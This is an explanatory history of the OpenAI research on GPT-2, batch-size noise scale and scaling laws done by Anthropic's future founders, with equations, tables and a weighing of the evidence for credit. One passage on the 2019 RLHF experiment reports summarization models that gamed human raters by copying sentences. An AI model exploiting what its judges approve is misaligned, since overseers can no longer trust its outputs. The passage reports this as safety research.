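# What Anthropic's founders did on GPT-2, GPT-3 and scaling laws at OpenAI, and whether their departure spread that knowledge

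## Who were these researchers, and what did they work on?

Anthropic is the American artificial intelligence company that makes the Claude models. Seven people who had worked at OpenAI, the San Francisco laboratory that later released ChatGPT, founded it in 2021. Most of them had spent the preceding years on OpenAI's early language models, GPT-2 and GPT-3, or on its scaling laws, which are measurements of how a language model's quality relates to its size, its data and the computing power used to train it. Today's chatbots build on that work, so people still argue about how much the seven contributed to it and what happened to their knowledge after they left.

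### The technical terms

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Given "The capital of France is", it assigns a probability to every possible next piece, perhaps 0.9 to "Paris", 0.01 to "Lyon" and tiny values to everything else. To write, the model picks one of these pieces, adds it to the text and predicts again. The pieces, called tokens, are whole words or fragments of words. For example, "unhelpfully" might be split into "un", "help" and "fully".

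Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the network. A straight line has two, its slope and its height, and changing either one moves the line. GPT-3 has 175 billion. The GPT models all use the transformer, a network design that Google researchers published in 2017. For each token, a transformer computes how relevant each earlier token is and takes more information from the more relevant ones. In "Maria shut the letter in the drawer and locked it", the network can draw heavily on "drawer" when it processes "it". During training, a transformer processes all the tokens of a passage at once, which suits modern chips and helps explain why transformers could grow so large.

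Loss measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. For one token it is −ln(*p*), where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token was "Paris" and the model gave it a probability of 0.9, the loss is 0.11; at 0.5 it is 0.69, and at 0.01 it is 4.6. Researchers average this over a large sample of text, and lower is better.

Pretraining is the first and most expensive stage of training. The parameters start out random, the model predicts each next token in an enormous body of text, and after each batch an algorithm adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the loss. The text needs no labels, because the right answer is always the token that comes next. Before 2020, a company that wanted to sort film reviews into favourable and hostile would typically take a pretrained model and train it further on labelled reviews. In *Language Models are Few-Shot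 Learners*, the paper that introduced GPT-3, Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020) wrote that this usually required thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples for each new task. They tested whether a big enough model could manage with 10 to 100 examples placed in the prompt and no further change to its parameters, an approach called few-shot learning.

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations that training takes. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, estimate it by counting. Each parameter takes part in one multiplication and one addition when the model reads a token, and working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token, or

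$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

with *N* parameters and *D* tokens. A model with 1.5 billion parameters that reads 23 billion tokens once therefore needs about 2 × 10²⁰ operations. A machine performing 10¹⁵ operations a second would finish in roughly two and a half days.

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, had 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-3 followed in May 2020 and was more than a hundred times larger. In the GPT-3 paper, Brown and colleagues describe their basic method as close to GPT-2's, with a bigger model, more varied data and longer training. Much of the argument over credit is therefore about who saw that enlarging the model would improve results, and who could get the larger model to run.

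A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's loss from its parameters, data or training compute. In the fit that Kaplan and colleagues published, doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by 0.95, provided that data and training time are not limiting the model. The relation held over a very wide range of sizes. Ten doublings, about a thousandfold increase in parameters, would reduce the loss to 59% of its starting value. A laboratory with such a formula can train small, cheap models and use them to forecast the loss of an expensive one before paying to train it.

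### The seven founders and their jobs

Lists of Anthropic's founders differ by one name. The company counts seven. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before it sold shares to the public, names Dario Amodei and Daniela Amodei "together with our five other co-founders". The Chinese business site 虎嗅网 named the other five in *Anthropic纳斯达克上市* (2026), when the shares began trading that November: Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. The Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* gives the same total.

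The extra name is Benjamin Mann, a GPT-3 researcher who joined Anthropic at the start. Here, "the founders" means the seven people to whom Anthropic gives founders' legal rights, so Mann is named separately. This choice of label makes no technical difference. The GPT-3 paper lists Mann as one of four equal first contributors, and he took whatever he knew about training such a model with him when he left OpenAI.

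Dario Amodei's career at OpenAI is the best documented. He trained as a biophysicist and came from Google in mid-2016, according to a 2026 Wall Street Journal article by Keach Hagey and Berber Jin that To Vima republished. According to his LinkedIn profile, he led the safety team from 2016 to 2018, then became research director and finally vice president of research. Hagey and Jin date the last promotion to around November 2019, when Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, emailed the board about it. Amodei was therefore head of safety for less than half of his time at OpenAI, and not during the years of GPT-2 and GPT-3, though some accounts of Anthropic's origins still describe him that way. The description has some basis, since he seems to have kept some responsibility for safety research after 2018, and on his website he calls himself a co-inventor of reinforcement learning from human feedback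 (RLHF), a way of training a model towards outputs that people prefer.

His sister Daniela Amodei joined OpenAI from the payments company Stripe in about 2018. Greg Brockman, an OpenAI co-founder and later its president, recruited her. She managed engineers and hired staff, and for a time she co-led the language project with Alec Radford, whose work began the GPT series. Her last title there was vice president of safety and policy, according to the investment site Inter Capital's *Meet the father of Claude*.

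Jared Kaplan is a theoretical physicist who kept his post at Johns Hopkins University while he worked with OpenAI; both 2020 papers list the two affiliations. Sam McCandlish, also a physicist by training, led the scaling-law research with him. He and Kaplan had already published a paper with Dario Amodei in 2018 on how many examples a network should process at a time. Tom Brown, an engineer, worked on the software behind the scaling-law experiments and was then listed first on the GPT-3 paper.

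The remaining two were Jack Clark and Chris Olah. Clark, a former Bloomberg journalist, joined in 2016 and was head of policy when he left. Olah came from Google in 2018 and led work on interpretability, the study of what computations happen inside a trained network. The GPT-3 paper has 31 authors, including Clark but not Olah or Daniela Amodei.

### From 2016 to 2021

- Mid-2016: Dario Amodei joined OpenAI, which was then a non-profit laboratory less than a year old.
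- 2017: OpenAI dismissed between 10% and 20% of its 60 staff, among them one future founder of Anthropic, as Hagey and Jin report. The same year Amodei wrote "Big Blob of Compute", a 26-page internal essay arguing that machine intelligence is essentially a function of scale. The essay is described by 龙, in *一场改变AI格局的决裂！OpenAI与Anthropic的隐秘恩怨往事*, a Chinese summary of reporting by Kevin Roose for The Atlantic.
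- 2018: Elon Musk, until then the main funder, left. Radford and colleagues built the first GPT, with about 100 million parameters.
- February 2019: OpenAI announced GPT-2.
- November 2019: Altman told the board that Amodei would be vice president of research.
- January 2020: Kaplan, McCandlish and eight co-authors published the scaling laws.
- May 2020: OpenAI introduced GPT-3.
- December 2020: Amodei announced at a staff meeting that he was leaving with several colleagues. OpenAI made it public on 29 December.
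- 2021: The group founded Anthropic.

### How far to trust the evidence

Author lists are good evidence of who took part, but they show very little about how much each person did. They also favour some kinds of work over others. Daniela Amodei helped to lead the language project, but the two 2020 papers don't show that she worked at OpenAI.

Contribution statements are better evidence. Kaplan and colleagues state who led the research, who wrote the transformer code and who assembled the text, and they say Dario Amodei "provided guidance throughout the project". They wrote this in January 2020, when everyone concerned still worked together and there was no rival company to claim credit for. But the statement is brief, and "guidance" could mean anything from a monthly conversation to choosing the research question.

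The founders and OpenAI have also written about this work. Amodei writes that he "led the development of large language models like GPT-2 and GPT-3". In its farewell notice, OpenAI (2020) credited him with "collaborating with the team to build GPT‑2 and GPT‑3" and with setting the research direction jointly with Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist. These accounts differ on how much of the work he led, which is roughly the question this history has to answer. The notice was a courtesy and carelessly written. It gives his time at the company as both "nearly five years" and four and a half, and only the second fits a start in mid-2016. Still, it shows that OpenAI acknowledged his large part in both models before the two companies competed. The founders' later interviews are most useful for what they thought they were doing and the order in which things happened. They are less reliable on who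 deserves credit, because the founders' reputations, and by now their fortunes, depend partly on the answer.

The journalism gives the most behind-the-scenes detail and needs to be read with the most care. Hagey and Jin drew on current and former employees of both companies and on people close to the leaders, mostly without naming them. Roose interviewed more than 150 people and obtained internal emails and chat logs, according to the Chinese technology outlet 量子位, in *好多瓜！Altman与Dario闹掰内幕给我看爽了* (2026). Hagey has also written a biography of Altman, but her account gives plenty of support to the founders' story that they left over safety, while adding slights and power struggles, as The Decoder's *Anthropic reportedly views itself as the antidote to OpenAI's tobacco industry approach* points out.

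These people fell out partly over credit. Amodei told others that Altman played down his role, and the 2019 promotion came with a promise of as much publicity as Brockman and Sutskever got. An unnamed colleague who recalls who built GPT-3 is therefore speaking on a disputed point, and may well have taken a side. Emails and memos from the time are safer evidence than memories, though people wrote them for their own purposes too. For example, 龙 reports that Amodei began keeping a record of times he believed Altman had misled him.

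For example, five people told Roose that OpenAI's leaders had considered auctioning rights to its future technology to governments. A company spokesperson replied that OpenAI had briefly considered becoming an international project but had never considered selling such technology to any country. Amodei attacked the plan in a December 2017 email, so it is hard to believe that there was no plan. Any judgment of how seriously people meant it still depends on whose recollection one accepts.

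### Two questions about what would have happened otherwise

People who argue about the founders' influence tend to conflate two counterfactuals, or questions about how events would have gone if someone had acted differently. Each compares what happened with a different alternative.

The first question is how much later, if at all, large language models would have arrived if the people who later founded Anthropic had never worked on GPT-2, GPT-3 or the scaling laws at OpenAI, and OpenAI and everyone else had carried on without them.

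The second question is whether knowledge that spread to other laboratories would have stayed at OpenAI if the same people had done the same work and not left. It concerns diffusion, the spread of a capability from the laboratory that first had it to others, and especially tacit knowledge, the know-how that people acquire by practice and that a published paper does not fully convey. The group could have been indispensable to GPT-3 and still have spread little by leaving, if competitors could already learn what they needed from the papers. It could also have spread a great deal even if others at OpenAI could have done the same work.

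Reuters suggested in *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) that the boom in generative AI might have come more slowly without the rivalry between the two companies. That is a different question from what the founders did at OpenAI or whether their departure spread what they knew. Competitors can speed each other up without learning anything from each other, so evidence that the rivalry sped up the boom is not by itself evidence that the founders carried knowledge out of OpenAI.

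## Where did OpenAI's bet on scale come from, and who made GPT-2?

Several people at OpenAI believed early on that models would keep improving as they got bigger and were trained with more computing power. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, seems to have held this view before Dario Amodei did. Amodei wrote out the argument for it and, with Sam McCandlish and Jared Kaplan, began to measure the effect of scale. GPT-2 came out of Alec Radford's research, and Amodei was the only one of its six authors who later co-founded Anthropic.

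### Speech recognition and the "Big Blob of Compute"

Amodei's first job in AI was at the Chinese search company Baidu, where he joined Andrew Ng's group in about 2014 to work on speech recognition. He described his experiments there in a 2023 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO) — The hidden pattern behind every AI breakthrough*. He added layers to the network, trained it for longer and gave it more data. The results showed very consistent patterns. As a newcomer, he didn't know other researchers weren't thinking this way, and he assumed he had learned something about speech.

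In December 2015 the Baidu group published its system, Deep Speech 2, and reported that the error rate fell by about 40% with each tenfold increase in training data. A rule of this kind had therefore been published for speech before OpenAI had done any research. Amodei is listed first among more than thirty authors, but the order is alphabetical and doesn't indicate how much he contributed.

Amodei met Sutskever shortly before OpenAI opened. He told Patel that one of the first things Sutskever said to him was "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei took this to mean that his speech results were one case of a general pattern, in which a network will improve if researchers give it good data and enough room and otherwise don't interfere. Over the next two years he looked for the same pattern elsewhere and found it in OpenAI's work on the video game Dota 2 and in robotics, which many people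 regarded as a counterexample because data was so scarce.

He set this out in his 2017 memo, "The Big Blob of Compute". Outsiders know its contents mainly from Amodei's later recollections and from Kevin Roose's reporting. In a 2026 interview with Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*, Amodei summarised the thesis as a claim that clever new methods matter very little and that a handful of basic ingredients matter a great deal. He thought he had listed seven:

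- the amount of raw compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- the length of training
- a training objective that keeps working as models grow, such as predicting the next token
- two items about numerical stability, which means keeping the numbers inside the network in a range where training doesn't break down

So the memo had a broader focus than its title. Two of the seven ingredients concern data, and two more are engineering problems that somebody has to solve before extra compute helps.

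The memo's date is slightly uncertain. Amodei puts it in 2017 but also told Patel that GPT-1 "had just come out", and OpenAI released GPT-1 in June 2018. He may have been thinking of the period when Radford was building the model. The memo's influence is harder to establish. In the Chinese summary of Roose's article, 龙 writes that it pushed OpenAI's research directly towards large language models. Amodei says that it wasn't about language models in particular, and that he also had robotics and game-playing in mind. His version is more believable because it gives him less credit.

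Sutskever had been working on large neural networks for longer than Amodei. He was a co-author of AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that persuaded much of the field, Amodei included, that neural networks were starting to work. He also led a 2014 project that applied large networks to translation. *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners* (Radford, Wu and colleagues, 2019), which presented GPT-2, cites three examples in its first sentence of what large datasets and high-capacity models could do: AlexNet, the translation system and Deep Speech 2. Sutskever co-wrote the first two. The story about his remark to Amodei relies on Amodei's memory, but Amodei had no obvious reason to invent a story that credits a rival company's co-founder with his own central insight.

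Amodei claims that he was the one who would "formalize a lot of these things", which fits the documents. The claim also fits his statement to the Council on Foreign Relations that he and his future co-founders were among the first to recognise scaling in 2019 and 2020, provided that "recognise" means establishing it for language models rather than having the idea.

In 2017 he was betting on scale, and over the next two years he and his colleagues looked for evidence that the bet was a good one. He told Patel that when he first saw the scaling of language models in 2019, he gave it about a 50% chance of leading where he hoped, which was still far more than most people gave it. In an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he said GPT-2 gave him confidence.

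### Measuring how fast training runs were growing

In May 2018 Amodei and Danny Hernandez, a colleague who later moved to Anthropic, published OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018). They estimated how much computation had been used to train well-known AI systems since 2012. The amount used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months, growing more than 300,000-fold in total. Moore's law, under which chip capacity doubles roughly every two years, would have given a sevenfold increase over the same period.

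They measured computation in petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations a second for a day. When a publication described a network fully, they counted its operations. Otherwise they multiplied the number of chips by their speed and the days of training, usually assuming that the chips did useful work a third of the time. The two methods gave 0.30 and 0.25 petaflop/s-days for Deep Speech 2, and 0.0054 and 0.0058 for AlexNet. They aimed to be right within a factor of two or three, which was accurate enough for a trend that covers a factor of 300,000. A later recount of the years 2012 to 2022 gave a longer doubling time of 5.7 months.

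Amodei and Hernandez attributed most of the growth to researchers finding ways to use more chips at once and being willing to pay for them, rather than to better chips. From 2012 to 2014, most projects used between one and eight chips. From 2014 to 2016, large projects used 10 to 100, but adding more brought diminishing returns. After that, new methods let projects use more chips effectively, at least for some applications.

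The essay has a gap as an argument for scale. Amodei and Hernandez wrote that in many domains more compute "seems to lead predictably to better performance", but they measured only the compute that laboratories had used, not the resulting performance. Their appendix lists important results that needed very little compute, including the original transformer, which took 0.089 petaflop/s-days, less than a third of the estimate for Deep Speech 2.

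### How many chips can work on one model at once?

The essay left open whether the number of chips could keep rising. Adding chips speeds up training only if the work can be split between them, usually by enlarging the batch, the set of examples that the network processes before each adjustment of its parameters. Each chip processes a share of the batch. Beyond some batch size, though, extra examples add almost nothing and the money spent processing them is wasted. In 2018 researchers mostly found that size by trial and error.

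In December 2018, *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, by McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei, proposed a way to predict it. The method uses the gradient, a list of numbers that give the direction and rate at which the loss changes as each parameter increases. The training algorithm moves each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The true gradient is an average over all possible data, which nobody can compute, so the algorithm estimates it from a batch. A small batch gives a noisy estimate, just as a poll of ten voters does.

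They asked how much one step can be expected to reduce the loss if it follows a noisy estimate. Write *G* for the true gradient, Σ for the covariance matrix that records how gradients vary between single examples, *B* for the batch size, *ε* for the size of the step and *H* for the curvature of the loss (the matrix of its second derivatives). After one step the expected loss is approximately

$$L - \varepsilon |G|^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\varepsilon^2\left(G^{T}HG + \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{B}\right)$$

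The term −*ε*|*G*|² is the gain from moving in the right direction. The last term is the penalty for overshooting, and noise makes it worse, though less so as the batch grows. With the best possible step size, the improvement comes to

$$\Delta L(B) = \frac{\Delta L_{\max}}{1 + \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}}/B}, \qquad \mathcal{B}_{\text{noise}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)}{G^{T}HG}$$

where Δ*L*<sub>max</sub> is the improvement that a perfect gradient would allow. The quantity 𝓑<sub>noise</sub> is the gradient noise scale. Curvature is expensive to compute, so they usually assumed that it was the same in every direction. *H* then cancels and leaves

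$$\mathcal{B}_{\text{simple}} = \frac{\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma)}{|G|^2}$$

The noise scale is the total variance of the gradient across examples, divided by the squared length of the true gradient. For example, if a network has two parameters and a true gradient of (3, 4), the squared length is 25. If the variances of the two components across examples are 1,000 and 1,500, the noise scale is 2,500 ÷ 25, or 100 examples.

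The formula shows when adding more chips stops being worthwhile. If the noise scale is 1,000, a batch of 100 gives 9% of the greatest possible improvement per step, a batch of 1,000 gives 50% and a batch of 10,000 gives 91%. Increasing the batch from 100 to 1,000 therefore makes each step more than five times as effective, while increasing it from 1,000 to 10,000 takes ten times as much computation and makes each step less than twice as effective.

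For a whole training run, McCandlish and colleagues derived a trade-off between the number of steps *S* and the number of examples *E*:

$$\left(\frac{S}{S_{\min}} - 1\right)\left(\frac{E}{E_{\min}} - 1\right) = 1$$

Here *S*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest steps that could reach a given loss with any batch size, and *E*<sub>min</sub> is the fewest examples. They called *E*<sub>min</sub>/*S*<sub>min</sub> the critical batch size and predicted that it would roughly equal the noise scale. A run at this batch size takes twice the minimum number of steps and examples, which is a reasonable compromise between time and money.

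Measuring the noise scale takes almost no extra computation. When many chips share a batch, each computes a gradient from its own portion, and the system then averages them. The small-batch gradients are noisier than the averaged one and so tend to be longer, and the researchers could estimate the noise from the difference in length. To test the prediction, they also measured the critical batch size directly, which took much more computation. They trained networks at many batch sizes, tuned the step size separately for each, and fitted the trade-off curve. Some of their averages over a training run were as follows.

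| Task | Noise scale | Critical batch size |
|---|---:|---:|
| Compressing images of house numbers (autoencoder) | 2 | 40 |
| Recognising handwritten digits | 900 | 200 |
| Recognising photographs (ImageNet) | 30,000 | 15,000 |
| Predicting text, in tokens | 150,000 | 100,000 |
| Playing Dota 2 one against one, in frames | 300,000 | 3,000,000 |

The prediction was off by a factor of 20 for the house numbers and 10 for Dota. Since critical batch sizes run from tens to millions, even a rough prediction was useful. The prediction was closest for text, but that test used a small network of an older type, with one layer and sequences of 20 tokens.

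For anyone planning a giant language model, the most important finding was that the noise scale grew during training as the loss fell. Larger models reached a higher noise scale only because they reached a lower loss. Better models could therefore use bigger batches, and more chips, without waste. GPT-1's batches held about 33,000 tokens. A model trained on 300 billion tokens would need about nine million successive updates with batches of that size, but 150,000 with batches of two million tokens. With enough chips to complete each update in a second, training would take 106 days with the smaller batches and less than two days with the larger ones.

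OpenAI announced the paper in *How AI training scales* (2018), which described the result as "removing one potential limit to further growth of AI systems". The group used the noise scale again in its scaling-law experiments on transformers, and OpenAI used it in training GPT-3.

The noise scale now looks like a poor measure of how large a batch can usefully be. Merrill, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Batch Size Revisited*, tested it on OLMo, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI, with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters. They took copies of the models saved at different points in training, trained each for 2 billion more tokens with several batch sizes, and looked for the size at which the loss began to get worse. The noise scale was too low by several orders of magnitude. Merrill and colleagues point to two doubtful assumptions in its derivation: that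 curvature is the same in every direction, and that the training algorithm follows the plain gradient. Language models are normally trained with Adam, which rescales the gradient for each parameter.

If the estimate was also too low at OpenAI, training would have been slower but the model no worse, because a model still trains well with a batch below the critical size. The idea of a critical batch size has held up, and Merrill and colleagues built their own method on it.

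The noise-scale paper is the clearest early example of the future founders working together. Three of them wrote it, Jack Clark helped edit the announcement, and Chris Olah commented on a draft. The three thanked Paul Christiano, then a safety researcher at OpenAI, for the initial ideas. A team that included Greg Brockman and Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, made the Dota measurements. Statisticians had long used similar quantities to choose sample sizes, and the three also cited earlier work on scaling by Joel Hestness and colleagues at Baidu. The paper's new contribution was to measure the noise scale systematically across many tasks.

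### Why safety researchers wanted larger models

Amodei was worried about AI and ran OpenAI's safety team for his first two years there. He and his colleagues had two reasons for studying scale rather than trying to slow AI's growth.

One was forecasting. In *AI and compute*, OpenAI argued that even a reasonable chance of rapid progress made it critical to start work on safety and malicious use straight away. Seven months later it made the same case for the noise scale, adding that policymakers needed measurements like this to predict what future systems would be like. But a method for predicting how many chips a model can use also helps developers use them. OpenAI's announcement presented the result as both a warning and a practical advantage in training new models.

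The other reason was RLHF, or training on human preferences. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei, Tom Brown and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, published a method for training a system on a goal that nobody can write as a formula. A person watches two short clips of a simulated robot and picks the better one. A second network learns from many such choices to predict which behaviour people prefer, and the robot then trains to score well on those predictions. About 900 comparisons were enough to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip.

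The researchers hoped eventually to train systems to be honest and tactful and to judge harm, none of which a backflip involves. People discuss these qualities in language, so the method required a system that could produce sentences worth comparing. The language models of 2017 were too weak for this, and Amodei has since said that this was why the group wanted to scale them up.

Daniel Ziegler and seven colleagues, including Brown, Amodei, Radford, Christiano and GPT-2's joint first author Jeffrey Wu, carried out the plan in September 2019. They started from a version of GPT-2 with 774 million parameters. Workers read four continuations of a passage and chose the best. The team trained a second network to predict those choices, then trained GPT-2 to write text that the network scored highly, with a penalty for straying too far from its original writing. With 5,000 comparisons they could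 shift its style, for instance towards cheerful text, and people preferred the result to the original model's 86% of the time.

The models did less well at summarizing. After 60,000 comparisons, they mostly copied whole sentences from the article. The workers rated these summaries highly, and the researchers suspected that the workers were relying on simple rules of thumb, since copied sentences are at least accurate. This discovery was useful for safety research because it was an early case of a language model learning what its judges found easy to approve.

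The 2019 experiment makes it hard to dismiss the safety motive as something the founders invented later. Within months of having a good enough model, they did what they say they had planned to do. But that doesn't show that OpenAI built GPT-2 for safety research. In the GPT-2 paper, Radford and colleagues say they wanted a general system that could learn tasks without a hand-labelled dataset for each. Ziegler's team also used a model half the size of the full GPT-2, so RLHF research alone hardly required the largest one. More likely, Radford's programme and the safety researchers' plans both needed a capable language model at the same time.

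### From GPT-1 to GPT-2

Anthropic's founders made no visible contribution to GPT-1. Radford, Narasimhan, Tim Salimans and Sutskever described it in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They trained a 12-layer transformer to predict the next token in more than 7,000 unpublished books, then trained it a little further on labelled examples of each task, which required almost no change to the network. It beat the best existing results on 9 of 12 tests, many of which other researchers had tackled with networks designed for that one purpose. On a test of choosing the right ending for a story, it beat the previous best by 8.9 percentage points.

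These results were about pretraining more than size, but Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 convinced him about language. To predict text well, a model has to learn arithmetic, plots and what characters know. GPT-1 showed that a little further training could turn this into useful skills, and the internet had almost unlimited text for training a larger model.

GPT-2 was that larger model, and Radford and colleagues hoped it would not need the further training. They reasoned that the web already contains demonstrations of many tasks. For example, an article may quote a sentence in French and then give the English, so a model trained only to predict text accurately should learn to translate. They called their test of this idea zero-shot, meaning that the model gets no labelled examples and no training for the task.

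They needed varied training text of decent quality, and Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages, contained too much gibberish. Instead, they collected every page that users of the discussion site Reddit had linked to in a post with a score of at least 3, reasoning that somebody had found it worth reading. The 45 million links yielded about 8 million documents, or 40 gigabytes of text, and they named the collection WebText. They removed Wikipedia because many tests draw on it, so the training data might have contained the answers.

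GPT-2 kept nearly the same design as the original GPT. Radford and colleagues doubled the length of text the model could take into account, to 1,024 tokens, and used batches of 512 such passages, or roughly half a million tokens. They also moved the steps that rescale the numbers between layers and reduced some of the starting values in deeper networks. Both changes were for numerical stability, which the last two items on Amodei's list cover, but there is no evidence that he suggested them.

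They trained four models on the same text. The smallest was the size of GPT-1 and the largest was 13 times that size. The table gives their results on two benchmarks. LAMBADA tests whether a model can guess the last word of a passage when people would need to read at least 50 tokens of it to do so. WikiText-103 measures how well a model predicts Wikipedia articles. Its score is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss, and lower is better. A perplexity of 17 means that the model is about as unsure as if it were choosing evenly among 17 words.

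| Model | LAMBADA accuracy | WikiText-103 perplexity |
|---|---:|---:|
| Best earlier result | 59.2% | 18.3 |
| 117 million parameters | 46.0% | 37.5 |
| 345 million | 55.5% | 26.4 |
| 762 million | 60.1% | 22.1 |
| 1,542 million (GPT-2) | 63.2% | 17.5 |

GPT-2 set new records on seven of eight language-modelling datasets without training on any of them. On CoQA, a set of questions about short passages, it scored 55 out of 100. That equalled or beat three of four earlier systems, which had trained on more than 127,000 example questions. It did badly on the One Billion Word Benchmark, where its perplexity was 42 against a previous best of 22, probably because the sentences in that dataset are shuffled, which destroys the context.

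For believers in scale, the comparison between the four models mattered more than the records. The models shared the same data and design, so size was the main difference, and the larger ones nearly always did better. The largest model's predictions were still improving when training stopped, so it could have learned more from WebText. But accuracy on LAMBADA rose by about six percentage points per doubling of size between the two smallest models, and by about three between the two largest. With four sizes and no formula relating size to performance, nobody could predict from these results how good a model a hundred times larger would be.

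The breadth of the training data mattered as well as size. Amodei told Patel that GPT-1 generalised poorly to other kinds of writing because it was trained on only a narrow range of books, and that models generalised better when trained on a broad sample of the internet. He remembered giving GPT-2 a list of house sizes and prices and watching it continue the pattern, using a crude form of a statistical method it hadn't been explicitly trained to perform.

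### Who did what on GPT-2

The best evidence of who made GPT-2 is the order of names on its paper. Radford and Wu come first, with a note that they contributed equally, and Radford is the contact for questions. Rewon Child and David Luan follow. Amodei and Sutskever come last, with a separate note that they contributed equally. In machine learning, the first authors have usually done most of the research and the last authors have usually supervised it.

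On that reading, GPT-2 was chiefly the work of Radford and Wu. Radford had also led the research on GPT-1, so he is the one person who contributed to the whole line of models. Amodei and Sutskever directed the work as equals. The paper doesn't list individual contributions, and Child's and Luan's shares remain unclear. This account is consistent with Amodei's statement that he "led the development" of GPT-2, if he meant that he was in charge of it, but not with any claim that he or his co-founders built it. He told Patel that he "saw up close" the transition from GPT-1 to GPT-2, which sounds like a research director's view.

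As managers, the founders had more control than the paper suggests. According to the Wall Street Journal account carried by To Vima, Daniela Amodei was leading the language project jointly with Radford when Brockman asked to join it. Dario Amodei, then research director, did not want him involved. Brockman appealed to Sam Altman, who lobbied on his behalf. Daniela refused, and offered to give up her position rather than take him on. At a staff meeting, Dario listed reasons for keeping Brockman out, including that Radford didn't want to work with him. Altman and Brockman gave way, but Radford was mortified that his preferences had been used in a fight between executives.

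The newspaper doesn't name its sources or date the quarrel precisely. *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI's announcement of GPT-2, lists Daniela Amodei and Clark among its authors, which is some support for her role. It also says that OpenAI was withholding the full model at first for fear of misuse.

If the account is right, the Amodeis decided who could work on OpenAI's most important research. That makes it harder to estimate how much the language project depended on them, because they kept Brockman off it. He was a prolific programmer who had worked on the Dota system, one of the largest training efforts of its time, and he would probably have worked on the language project if they had never come to OpenAI.

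## What did the scaling-law papers find, and who did the work?

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and eight colleagues published formulas that OpenAI had lacked when it built GPT-2. They found that a language model's loss falls along a smooth curve as its parameters, data or training compute grow, which has held up. Their rule for dividing a compute budget between a larger model and more text put too much into size, and researchers at DeepMind corrected it two years later.

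### The experiments

Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, the largest about the size of GPT-2. They used WebText2, a 23-billion-token dataset that added ten more months of Reddit links to GPT-2's collection, and set aside 660 million of those tokens to measure the loss. They also trained models on subsets as small as 22 million tokens to see the effect of a shortage of text.

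Three details of the set-up turned out to matter a great deal. Most runs used a batch size of about half a million tokens, whatever the size of the model. Most also used the same schedule for the learning rate, which sets how far the parameters move at each step. The rate rose during the first 3,000 steps, called the warm-up, and then fell gradually to zero over 250,000 steps.

Kaplan and colleagues also left the embedding out of *N*, their parameter count. The embedding is a table that turns each token in a language model's vocabulary into a list of numbers. When they included this table, models with different numbers of layers seemed to follow different curves, but when they left it out, nearly all of the models fell on a single line.

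### Three power laws

In a power law, multiplying one quantity by a fixed factor always multiplies the other by a fixed factor. Kaplan and colleagues fitted one for each ingredient, on the condition that the other two were not holding the model back:

$$L(N) = \left(\frac{8.8\times10^{13}}{N}\right)^{0.076} \qquad L(D) = \left(\frac{5.4\times10^{13}}{D}\right)^{0.095} \qquad L(C) = \left(\frac{3.1\times10^{8}}{C}\right)^{0.050}$$

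*C* is measured in petaflop/s-days, and the compute law assumes that compute is divided optimally between parameters and data. The informative numbers are the exponents, which determine how quickly loss falls with scale. The large constants depend on how the text is split into tokens and have no deeper meaning.

| What grows tenfold | Exponent | Loss afterwards, as a share of its old value |
|---|---:|---:|
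| Parameters | 0.076 | 84% |
| Data | 0.095 | 80% |
| Compute, divided in the best way | 0.050 | 89% |

For a model with 1.5 billion parameters and plenty of text, the formula gives a loss of 2.30, which corresponds to giving the right token a probability of about 10%, on a geometric average. Ten times the parameters multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.076</sup>, or 0.84, which lowers it to 1.93 and raises the probability to about 14%. Another factor of ten lowers the loss to 1.62. Each step requires ten times as many parameters and reduces the loss by slightly less than the one before, so returns diminish at a known rate. Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of the curves flattening at the top of their range, but they knew the curves had to flatten eventually, because nobody can predict text perfectly.

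In practice a laboratory may be short of both parameters and data. One formula covers that case:

$$L(N,D) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_D} + \frac{D_c}{D}\right]^{\alpha_D}$$

The fitted values are α<sub>N</sub> = 0.076, α<sub>D</sub> = 0.103, N<sub>c</sub> = 6.4 × 10¹³ and D<sub>c</sub> = 1.8 × 10¹³. They differ slightly from the values above because this fit uses all the runs together. Kaplan and colleagues chose the formula so that it becomes the law for parameters when data is unlimited, and the law for data when the model is unlimited. They also wanted the penalty for limited data to shrink in proportion to 1/*D* when the dataset is large, as sampling errors usually do, though they admitted that this had a weaker theoretical basis.

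For a model with 1.5 billion parameters trained on 23 billion tokens, the formula gives a loss of 2.31. Making the model ten times larger without adding text lowers the loss to 2.09. With unlimited text, the larger model's loss would be 1.89, so the shortage of data prevents about half of the possible improvement. To keep that penalty small, data has to grow as *N*<sup>0.74</sup>, or roughly fivefold for every eightfold increase in parameters. The formula fitted well except on the smallest slice of text, which training could go through in 40 steps.

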